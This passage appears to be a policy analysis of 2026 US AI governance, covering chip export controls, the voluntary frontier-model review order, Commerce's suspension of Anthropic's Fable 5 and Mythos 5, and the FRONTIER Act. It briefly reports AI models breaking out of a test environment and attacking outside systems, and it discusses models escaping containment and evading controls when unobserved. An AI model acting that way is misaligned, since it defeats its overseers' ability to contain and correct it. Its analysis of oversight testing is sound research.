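This is partly because Commerce already has the legal power and the staff to license exports. A bill like OVERWATCH only has to specify how the department uses that power. A bill to license AI developers would have to create the power, assign it to an agency and define who counts as a developer, and opponents could attack each of these provisions.

The defense bill also helps because it is hard to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran, so he will have to sign almost anything the bill contains. But leaders negotiate this must-pass bill in private and can drop a provision without anyone having to vote against it, as they did with GAIN. Opponents of the 2026 measures wanted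 those dropped too. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for leaving out the chip provisions to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

Support in both parties extends beyond the headline bills. On April 22, 2026, Mast's committee approved two technical changes to export control law by 44 votes to 0, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). One set a ten-year limit for prosecuting violations, and the other concerned how agencies settle disputes over licenses. The issue is also politically useful to each party. Republicans can show that they are tough on China, and Mast said that his bill would keep chips "out of the hands of Chinese commie spies," according to The Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act*. Democrats can accuse Trump of selling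 out. Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press him on chips during Xi Jinping's visit in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

The costs of chip export controls fall on few companies, so most members of Congress represent no one who will obviously lose money if Nvidia can't sell to China. Political scientists would expect this concentration of costs to help the opposition too, since a company with a lot at stake lobbies harder than a public with a little. Banks complained at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN. In 2025 one rich opponent with access to the president was enough to prevail, but that leaves the opposition dependent on one company's reputation.

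That reputation collapsed in November 2026. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Huang says he doesn't believe she is a Chinese agent, and Beijing denies it. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he left. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had resisted rules for AI developers two months earlier, spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

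The three measures were in the Senate package four months before the scandal broke, and Mast's committee had voted six months before that. The scandal seems only to have removed the last obstacles. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, noted that Scott first signaled support for the bills on the morning of Huang's hearing. Nvidia also changed its behavior before any law required it to. In the week of the hearing, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that can track its processors for government audits.

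Existing powers, a must-pass bill, concentrated costs and support in both parties make it possible for a measure to pass, but all four were also present in December 2025, when the chip provision failed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the 2026 measures would pass, and he expected Trump to get something in return.

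### Does selling chips or denying them serve American security?

Opponents of these controls also argue from competition with China. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that Nvidia and Trump administration officials say selling chips to China is good for national security, because Chinese companies will then rely on American technology instead of Huawei's. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the H20 and H200 decisions, similarly argued that selling China chips a step behind the best would deprive Huawei of customers at home and of the revenue it needs to compete abroad.

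The case for selling chips to China depends on software as much as hardware. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use its tools, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Huawei's tools will remain immature if Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, giving other countries less reason to adopt them, but developers whom Washington forces off Nvidia will improve those tools themselves. The Internet Governance Project (2026) complains more broadly that Congress keeps restricting the ability of the world's leading digital companies to do business globally.

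Opponents of selling the chips to China start from what the buyers might do with them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Mast called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and described Alibaba and Tencent, two of the would-be customers, as Chinese military companies. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued more generally in his June 2026 Senate testimony that export controls preserve America's technological and economic advantages as well as its military ones. His case for denying the chips rests partly on the race with China, so both camps accept that the United States should stay ahead but disagree about whether selling chips to China extends or shortens its lead.

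The answer depends largely on whether a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip would otherwise have bought a Huawei one. If Huawei can make as many good chips as China wants, refusing to sell Nvidia chips gives Huawei the market and does little to limit China's computing power. If Huawei's output is limited, each Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's total computing power, and Huawei still sells everything it makes.

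The evidence favors the second possibility, at least for now. Huang conceded on December 3 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and buyers don't usually pay smugglers for what they can get at home. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia-powered computers abroad because they feared tighter rules. The MATCH Act follows from the same reasoning, since denying China chips works only as long as it can't build its own, and it needs foreign equipment to build them.

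The claim about dependence looks weak for a different reason. It assumes Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent, but Parameter reported in 2025 that China was discouraging them from buying even the chips Washington permitted. In December of that year, Sacks himself said China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

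The case for denial is less secure over a longer period. A government that can't rely on foreign chips has a strong reason to fund domestic ones, so controls may speed the growth of an industry that makes them useless. China set out to become self-sufficient in chips years before 2022, but the controls may well have increased its spending on that goal. The controls also burden allies. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to bring their rules into line with a policy they did not write.

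Legislators can vote for a control without settling this dispute, but the dispute explains why the controls keep changing. The goal of competing with China can justify either selling the H200 or banning it, so a president can reverse a control without changing the goal. Even when the law makes the goal clear, officials decide how hard to pursue it. In November, members of Congress criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, which he could have done without a new law.

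### What the controls ask of American developers

Chip controls place almost no safety duty on companies that develop AI in the United States. They govern who abroad may buy chips, rent them or obtain the machines to make them. An American laboratory can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford, train any model on them and release it untested, and none of the three measures in the defense bill would change that. In June 2026 Commerce did use export powers to make an American developer, Anthropic, withdraw two models, but it did so without any of these bills.

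Supporters of the controls distinguish them from AI regulation at home. In her opening statement at the December hearing, Warren called for aggressive action on AI but then put that issue aside. "No matter your view of AI regulation generally," she said, no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott spoke of slamming the door on chips for China and of winning a global race, but proposed no new duties for the companies competing in it. The two could agree on chip controls because doing so did not require either to compromise on domestic AI rules.

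Even if chip controls create time for caution, as Amodei hopes, they don't require American companies to use it that way. Some policies based on the denial argument could even speed up American development. If GAIN had passed, its most direct effect inside the United States would have been to give American AI companies priority access to chips.

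## Can a national-security argument put duties on American AI developers?

The threat argument began to affect American developers in 2026, though hardly in the form that advocates of AI rules had asked for. In June it led President Trump to sign an executive order that lets companies choose whether the government examines their strongest models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which gave companies reason to doubt how freely they could refuse government requests. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make testing or reporting a legal duty.

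### How a hacking model led to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities were so strong that the company did not release it to the public. People had warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks for years, but Mythos gave officials a specific product to worry about. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a leading part in White House AI policy afterward and reportedly belonged to a faction that wanted an order.

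Most of the draft that leaked in May directed federal agencies to defend their own networks. The part that concerned developers had three steps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would lead classified tests of models' hacking skill and set the score at which a model became a "covered frontier model." A developer could then ask whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners." Those partners would use it to find and repair flaws in important computer systems before the public got access.

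None of this was compulsory, and the drafters stated that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory license. CAISI already had agreements to test models from leading developers before release, so the order would mainly have brought in more agencies and given them a common procedure.

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on May 21, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on planes. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead." David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also pressed Trump overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously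 Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

It is hard to know how much China influenced the decision. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation," in which case the lead over China may have been only the most presentable reason. But it was the reason he gave for stopping a security measure that his own administration had spent months preparing. Not all of his supporters agreed with Sacks. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and more than 60 allied figures had asked Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

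### What changed between May 21 and June 2

Trump signed the order privately on June 2. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order gave the government access for up to 30 days instead of 90, and it required agencies to consult the secretary of commerce as well as the head of NIST, who works under the secretary. Some industry officials had wanted the access period cut to 14 days.

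In the signed order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30-day window comes before a model's release to trusted partners, who then have exclusive access for a time. The order puts no limit on that second stage, so a cooperative company could keep its model from the public for much longer than a month. Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) instead described a review lasting up to a month before public release.

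The clause barring mandatory licensing was in both the May draft and the June order, though several accounts present it as a difference between them. The race argument's effect between the two dates was to delay the order by 12 days and remove 60 days of review. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway."

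Cooksey's verdict is right about those 12 days but leaves out the months before them. In *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the law firm A&O Shearman describes a long debate inside the administration between worry about cyberattacks and the wish to avoid regulation. The leaked draft already let companies refuse to take part, which mattered far more than the number of days. An administration that had campaigned against AI rules issued the order because of the threat argument, but it left out duties on developers because of the race argument and a general dislike of regulation. Both arguments appear in the order's opening section, which credits American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and then warns of "new national security considerations."

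The shorter window may also have made the review more workable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, government testers would have two models to review at once under a 30-day window, rather than six under a 90-day window, but only a third as long to examine each one.

Just Security pointed out that the order cites no statute that would have let Trump make the review compulsory. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans." By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such an open-ended order to gain more control over AI companies.

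### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of the same model that the company had released to the public. The ban covered Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens, Fortune (2026) reported. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

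Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a method, found by researchers at Amazon, for getting around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic and the government had also spent weeks testing the safeguards before the launch. The company said that recalling every model with a weakness this narrow would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

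Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to reassure, so it had a strong reason to play the problem down. But the government published no evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the government had overreacted. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute, with clear and technically grounded rules.

The government had used export law, a tool made for the denial argument, to address a worry that belongs to the threat argument. Export law concerns what foreigners can obtain, but an American criminal could have misused Fable just as easily as a foreign one. The directive applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not comply any other way. A developer able to verify every user's citizenship might have kept serving Americans, including any who would misuse the model.

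Export controls were also a poor legal fit. When a customer abroad uses Fable, they send a question to a server and get an answer, while the model's weights usually stay in the United States, as Tech Policy Press explained. It is far from clear whether that counts as an export, according to Lawfare. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considered a more direct route, adding the models themselves to the list of controlled items. The list had no suitable category because Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the diffusion rule that would have created one.

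Anthropic's history with the administration made the action look worse. In February, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that label. The cyber concern may have been genuine, but a government that acts without published standards or evidence can't easily show that it isn't retaliating.

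Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, and the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organizations (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). By then foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the lesson they might draw as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Trump had postponed a voluntary review in May to protect America's lead. His administration's compulsory ban in June probably harmed that lead more than the review would have.

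### Is this licensing in practice?

OpenAI followed on June 26, when it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of releasing it widely. The company said it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) and used the phrase again in October in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI could legally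 have refused the request in June, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best products.

Conner's main fear is favoritism. He points out that under secret rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. He grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

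The system could fairly be called licensing in June and July, when OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, but it lacked most of what makes licensing tolerable. License applicants can normally read the standard and appeal a refusal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS. It is less clear whether companies still need approval in practice, because the administration has kept the rules secret.

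The White House finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, saying disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." The government has to list what it withholds in such a lawsuit, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list.

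The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers, dated from June 25 to September 17, that identify the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before officials completed the framework, so the government was evidently deciding who could use new models before it had finished writing the rules for those decisions. It cited a draft executive order dated May 24, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the framework.

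Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its hacking tests, attackers would learn which techniques it considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the program's legal basis or how a company can challenge a decision. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for publication. Large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In June the administration also reportedly told its testing body at Commerce to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

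Even as a security measure, the framework has a large gap because it does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, including Chinese systems such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for these systems, since it depends on developers cooperating. Yet a downloadable model with Mythos's skills would be more dangerous than Mythos, because nobody could withdraw it.

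### The bills that would create legal duties

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would group developers into tiers by size, and each tier would also have to meet the duties of the tiers below it. The thresholds and duties in the table come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

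| Developers covered | Threshold | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents to Commerce |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pass an annual independent audit; register with Commerce; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
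| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess, continuously and with full access, whether the company's precautions are adequate |

A violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The bill would also bar states from adding their own requirements on the same subjects, such as incident reports and outside audits for catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

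The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might help someone build a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon. It might also commit a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The threat argument is about models helping people build weapons, while the other two possibilities are closer to the safety argument, so a legislator who accepts either argument could vote for the bill.

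The sponsors mostly chose the safety argument. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), six members of Congress defend the bill by talking about catastrophic risk, clear rules in place of a patchwork of state laws, and keeping America in the lead. None of them uses the words "national security" or "China." Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the OpenAI model that had just broken out of its test environment, and said that guardrails and innovation were both needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries." She was using the race argument to reassure people who might think the bill would slow American companies. Trahan had put more weight on security in June, when she introduced an earlier draft by listing threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce," according to Gizmodo.

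The FRONTIER Act stalled anyway. In September, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said it would no longer advance. By late November, Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline. According to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on *New York Times* reporting, the outline would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would have to submit to outside evaluations and could receive corrective orders if they left serious risks unaddressed.

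The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is shorter and stricter. The Energy Department would run a testing program for the most advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part could not lawfully deploy its model. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The senators justify the bill by citing national security and public safety, and also mention civil liberties and jobs. The Energy Department suits the security argument because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already knows how to handle classified tests. Trahan prefers Commerce because she wants oversight to be visible to the public. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill had not become law by December 2026, although its sponsors pushed for a vote in September.

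The third effort is the negotiation among Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune over a Senate safety bill. The duties it would put on developers are the least settled of the three, and the argument for it was mainly about safety, since Coxon's warning had driven the talks. By late November, none of these efforts had produced a consensus bill.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors relied mainly on safety, and Hawley and Blumenthal combined safety with security, but both bills ran into similar obstacles. The choice of argument did not cause these obstacles. Several committees claim authority over AI, and their leaders compete for control. Members disagree about whether testing should be mandatory and whether federal law should override state laws. Trump has resisted broad regulation as a threat to American competitiveness. Supporters of chip controls avoided most of these obstacles by amending an existing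 licensing system and attaching their bills to the NDAA.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may then find it easier to get a hearing. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is expected to take over the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Senator John Hickenlooper has asked the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on the first day's agenda.

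### What kind of rule the threat argument produces

The main advantage of the threat argument is that it lets the government act quickly. Less than two months passed between the Mythos announcement and the signing of the order, and the directive to Anthropic took effect the evening it arrived. No bill on frontier models has moved nearly as fast. If a model really could help strangers shut down a hospital network, waiting for Congress would take too long.

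The resulting rules are narrow. The order's threshold depends only on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside it, even though CAISI tests for biological risks. The review also takes place shortly before release, and some dangers arise earlier. OpenAI was still testing the model that attacked outside systems in July, and a 30-day review before release might not have begun by then. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to addressing this problem because its reporting duties and emergency orders extend to models that a company uses internally.

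The order does not address lost jobs, harm to consumers or discrimination, such as that caused by biased hiring software. The same administration's Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the order. A coalition that uses the threat argument to win testing will probably have to fight for these other protections separately.

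Duties that depend on officials' discretion are also unstable. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, and the order lasts only as long as a president wants it. Commerce banned foreign access to Fable on a Friday evening and dropped the ban 18 days later, without having to justify either decision in public. This arrangement is in some ways worse for developers than a strict rule, which they could plan for. It also offers the public little protection, because an administration can stop asking for reviews as easily as it started.

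A better-drafted law could avoid much of this. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, roughly as happened to Anthropic, but under quite different conditions. The secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days, but anything further would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of each order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same ground. If Anthropic described the evidence of June 12 accurately, it showed a few minor software flaws, which would fall well short of the act's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

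The secrecy and discretion come from letting the executive branch respond to the threat of cyberattacks with powers it already has. Concern about cyberattacks doesn't require either one. Those powers also make a new law seem less necessary to the officials who hold them, since a president who can stop a release with a letter has little reason to ask Congress for a power that comes with hearings, deadlines and review by judges.

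### Can testing built for security also serve safety?

Some supporters of stronger rules welcomed the order despite all this. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order builds the basic structure a workable system would need, and that its failure was to leave the framework voluntary. Any system for overseeing frontier models needs a way to decide which models count, early access to those models, protection for companies' secrets, and officials who know how to run the tests. An agency that has these to test for cyberattack risks can add other tests later at much lower cost than starting from nothing.

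Tests of hacking skill are also useful to people who worry about losing control of AI. A model usually has to exploit a flaw in the software that contains it to escape from a test environment, so a model that is good at hacking is harder to contain. But these tests measure only what a model can do when asked. Testing whether it would try to escape unprompted requires different experiments, such as giving it a chance to evade its controls when it appears that nobody is watching. The order does not call for such experiments.

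The reply also assumes that the capacity exists. Khan complained in June that the administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had hired none of the experts it needed. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released that month would have given CAISI $300 million to evaluate frontier models over three years. An executive order can't supply that money, because only Congress can appropriate it. Safety researchers outside the government can't build on results that stay classified.

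## How is competition with China used to argue against AI rules?

President Trump called off the signing of his AI order in May 2026 to protect America's lead over China. American technology companies have used the same argument since at least 2018, first against privacy and antitrust rules, then against AI safety bills, and more recently to ask for a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. In this form, the race argument is that rules slow American companies down, China is close behind, and a Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules prevent.

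### The case against rules

Senator Ted Cruz used competition with China to argue against AI rules when he opened a May 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said the country that leads in AI will shape this century's global order, so America "has to beat China." He asked senators to choose between the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s and the heavier regulation of Europe. By his account, the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50% larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale. He added that European companies attract only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed his remarks the same day.

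The comparison with Europe is weaker than it sounds. Shale has nothing to do with technology rules, and the European Union's AI Act can't explain a gap that opened over three decades, because it came into force only in 2024. Cruz also cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a model for limiting state AI laws. That law barred certain taxes, initially for three years rather than the ten he mentioned, and left states free to protect consumers online.

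The argument depends more on how close China is. Sam Altman told Cruz at the hearing that the United States was ahead but China was not far behind, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. After DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, David Sacks said President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." But the order's requirements for developers were mostly about reporting, and DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that those requirements had held anyone back.

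In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, American Global Strategies, a firm that sells advice to businesses and draws on former national security officials, warns that copyright limits on training data would leave American intelligence agencies with worse tools than their rivals. NIPP (2026), a think tank that has long worked on nuclear arms control, argues that any agreement to slow down would slow only the United States, because Americans generally obey their own regulations while the Chinese Communist Party can ensure that nobody in China obeys the equivalent rules.

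The most troubling version of this argument accepts that AI is dangerous. Courtney Manning of the American Security Project argues that Chinese companies are far behind American ones on safety and that voters can't remove Chinese officials who let something go wrong (Manning (2025), in *AI Arms Race 01*). If somebody is going to build very powerful systems, a person who cares about safety might prefer the more careful country to get there first. Rules that slow that country down could then make the world less safe. Manning still wants controls that meet real security needs, and warns only that the United States could "regulate [itself] out of" dominance.

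How much a rule shortens a developer's lead depends on what the rule slows. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rival. A compulsory 30-day review would delay each release by a month, so the lead in released models would fall from six months to five. It would then stay at five, because the developer can train its next model while the government tests the last one. A rule that slowed research itself by 10% would be far more serious, because the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress every year and its whole lead in five years.

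Most of the testing and reporting proposals in Washington are more like the review than the permanent slowdown. They would also take staff time, and developers would lose a month of revenue and user feedback on each model. Cruz did not distinguish between the two kinds of rules when he warned against regulation of "even the supposedly benign kind."

### Who has used the argument, and against what

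Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate in April 2018 after a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of the site's users. He said American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. His notes, which a photographer captured, included a prepared answer to a possible question about breaking up Facebook, which was that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for stricter control of technology companies, quotes the notes in its history of the argument.

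In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. One flaw in the argument was that the Chinese government was enforcing its own antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent at the time. The Biden administration rejected the argument in an executive order, saying the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization."

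Opponents of AI safety rules took up the argument in 2024 to fight California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. Opponents had also argued that the bill would hurt startups and open-source developers, and there is little sign that the China argument decided the outcome. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

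Meta, Facebook's parent company, has been the biggest spender. It gave more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose ads called AI regulation "pro-China legislation," according to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that raised over $100 million. Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

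OpenAI's March 2025 submission for the administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings up the rivalry in every proposal, Transformer reports. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centers faster, to have the government use more AI, and to let companies train models on copyrighted work. The first two would plausibly help the United States compete, while the third would also save OpenAI a great deal of money on licenses and lawsuits. In September 2026 the company said it would support global safety standards even if they slowed progress, although China was still competing.

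Some of these people surely believe what they say about China, and a company can be right about a threat even when the argument serves its financial interest. But that interest is a reason to ask for evidence about the particular rule, which these campaigns rarely offered.

### The fight over state laws

Most binding AI rules in the United States come from the states, so opponents of AI rules now mainly seek federal preemption, which would override state laws. The argument that the country is in a race with China seems well suited to that goal. Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China an opening to surge ahead. American Global Strategies wants a pause of five to ten years on conflicting state rules.

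In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The argument about China failed even though Republicans controlled the Senate and were determined to pass the bill.

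The margin exaggerates the defeat, because Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had plainly lost. The real contest was among Republicans in the days before the vote. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws that protect children and performers, then withdrew because she thought the exceptions were too weak. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to losing the power to regulate. These Republicans could want to beat China as much as Cruz did and still oppose the moratorium. In terms of Chong and Druckman's model, they gave more weight to children and to the authority of the states.

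Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting preemption again by November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered using the annual defense bill to pass it, but congressional leaders left both preemption and the limits on Nvidia's chip sales out of the final text in December.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, so it also directed Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill. They were to leave state child safety laws alone, a concession on an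 issue that had done much to defeat the moratorium. New York's governor still signed a law on frontier models later that month.

By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering audits of AI developers in return. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required leading developers to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan proposed in July, would override fewer state laws.

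In 2025, supporters of preemption asked for ten years without state rules and offered no federal rules in return. In 2026, the leading bill offered federal duties on developers in exchange for narrower preemption, but this still did not win enough support. After the Democratic victory in November, supporters will probably have to offer more. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but think a federal standard could follow.

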